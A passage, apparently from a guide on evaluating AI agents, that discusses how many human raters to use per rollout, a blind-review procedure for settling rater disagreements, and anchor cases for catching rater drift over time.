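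The best way to estimate a success rate is to use one rater per rollout and correct the result using anchor cases. This recommendation doesn't count the effort the anchor cases require, and it assumes that raters make mistakes on them as often as on ordinary rollouts. Without the correction, a second rater becomes more worthwhile as the budget grows. At 1,200 verdicts, the total error with one rater is still 4.2 points, because covering more rollouts doesn't reduce the bias. Two raters and a tie-breaker bring it down to 2.3 points.

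Extra raters are also more useful when individual verdicts matter, as when a developer will train an agent on the rollouts that passed. Even an evaluator who uses one rater should have a second rater judge about a tenth of the rollouts, chosen at random, because otherwise there is no agreement figure to report.

### Settling disagreements

A tie-breaking vote is quick, but it doesn't explain why the raters disagreed. The procedure behind OSWorld-Pro is slower and does more to find the cause. Wang and colleagues first had reviewers read the annotators' work and comment on it, but the rollouts were so long that reviewers couldn't comment on everything. They changed the procedure as follows:

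1. Before anyone labels a rollout, an annotator scores the task's goal for clarity and safety from 1 to 5. Anything below 5 drops out.
2. The annotator labels every step.
3. The reviewer labels the same steps without seeing the annotator's labels.
4. The software shows where the two differ, and the reviewer writes one comment for each disputed step.
5. If they disagree on more than 5% of the steps, the rollout goes back to the annotator.

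The reviewer first judges each task blind, because a reviewer who has already seen an answer may simply accept it. The blind pass also lets evaluators measure how often independent judgements agree, which they should do before any discussion. But dropping unclear tasks makes agreement higher than it would be on ordinary requests. The reviewer's comments also shape the final labels, so one reviewer's consistent mistake can spread to several annotators.

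Recording why raters disagreed helps the evaluator decide what to do next. If a rater missed something on the screen, watching the rollout again resolves the disagreement. If the instruction has two reasonable readings, a third opinion only produces a majority for one of them. The evaluator should then choose a reading, write it into the guidelines and recheck earlier verdicts on that task, or report the affected rollouts as unclear. An agent with 50 successes, 45 failures and 5 unclear results in 100 rollouts has a success rate between 50% and 55%.

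### Using anchor cases to catch drift

Raters' standards can change over months of work, because they may get tired or become stricter as better agents raise their expectations. This is called rater drift, and it can look like a change in the agents. Say two agents both succeed half the time, and raters judge one in January and the other in June. If the raters wrongly pass 10% of failures in both months, but wrongly reject 10% of successes in January and 20% in June, the January agent scores 50% and the June agent scores 45%.

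Adding raters doesn't help if they all drift together, and their agreement may stay high as they do. Anchor cases can reveal the drift because their correct verdicts stay fixed. The evaluator mixes them in with the ordinary rollouts at a steady rate, as DeepMind did with its reference episodes, and doesn't tell raters which they are. The evaluator then counts how many known successes the raters rejected and how many known failures they passed in each period.

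The set needs known failures as well as known successes, unlike METR's. It also needs borderline cases, since raters can drift a long way and still reject an agent that presses keys at random. The set should be fairly large, because even with 100 known successes in each period, a fall in the raters' acceptance rate from 90% to 80% is only two standard errors. Checking each rater separately every week would mostly pick up noise, so it is better to pool results across raters or over several weeks.

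Raters may start to recognise anchor cases, so the evaluator should replace some of them regularly. It also helps to have raters judge old rollouts again. If raters in June judge a random sample of January's rollouts, mixed in with the new ones and with the earlier verdicts hidden, any change in those rollouts' scores must come from the raters or from chance, because the rollouts haven't changed.
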